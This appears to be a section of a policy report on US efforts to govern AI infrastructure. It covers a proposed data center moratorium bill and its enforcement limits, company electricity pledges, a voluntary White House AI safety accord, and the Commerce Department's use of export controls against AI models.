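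The Senate text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", as well as any site above 20 MW that uses liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack. A film company's data center could meet the second test even if it did no AI work. The bill would apply in Texas and off the grid because it covers sites regardless of how they get their electricity.

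The ban would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met three sets of demands and expressly ended it:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before their release, to make sure they are safe.
- Workers must share in the economic gains from AI, and policies must prevent AI from displacing their jobs.
- New data centers must not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment, must create union jobs without government subsidies, and must have the approval of affected communities.

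No Congress can bind a later one, so a future Congress could repeal the ban without meeting any of these demands, though it would have to pass a law to do so. AI companies now benefit when Congress can't agree, but under the moratorium they couldn't build until Congress acted.

The bill would not require anyone to test a model in the meantime. Developers could keep training models in existing data centers, although the ban on upgrades might stop them from installing newer chips. The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, which would make it harder to move construction abroad.

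Enforcement is the least developed part of the bill. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. But counties and states issue most of the permits a data center needs, and Congress can't order them to withhold those permits. The bill sets no fines and doesn't require utilities to refuse service. The Justice Department would probably have to ask a court to stop a developer that kept building.

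Neither chamber has passed the bill. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described it as unlikely to advance in either.

### What Washington has obtained without a new law

The Trump administration has also sought promises from states and companies. In January 2026 the White House's National Energy Dominance Council and the governors of PJM's 13 states agreed on nonbinding principles for the region. Besides the backstop auction, they wanted 15 years of guaranteed revenue for new power plants and an extension of the cap on capacity prices. Tiber Creek Group's *Bring Your Own Generation* (2026) describes the agreement as an effort to improve affordability and reliability.

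In March seven companies signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a promise to pay for the power their data centers need. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie, Chairman Latta, and Rep. Evans on the Introduction* lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Mondaq's *The New Political Economy of Data Center Power* argues that the pledge matters more for the standard it may set for other companies than for what it requires of these seven. Consumer advocates could cite it in state rate cases as evidence that the industry accepts these costs. In the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay*, Heinrich said he wanted his GRID Savings Act to give the commitment "teeth".

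A different agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, covers AI safety. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The first minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord is voluntary, and the reported commitments don't make a company's electricity supply depend on what its auditors find.

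The governors' principles and the company pledge deal with electricity and the accord deals with AI safety, but none of them covers both. Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI or its parent have signed up to both the pledge and the accord, so the administration could try to combine the two. For example, it could offer faster federal permits or federal land to companies that passed their audits. A company that didn't need the help could still refuse, and one that broke its promise would face a legal penalty only if the promise had become part of a contract, a permit or a law.

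On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, rather than any power over electricity, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on July 1, according to an October analysis in Lawfare. Congress wrote the export control law to protect national security and foreign policy. The law covers software and technology as well as physical goods, so the department could act on the models directly, without going through a utility or a data center's owner. It would be much harder to use the law against a model that a company trained in Virginia and gave only to Americans inside the United States.
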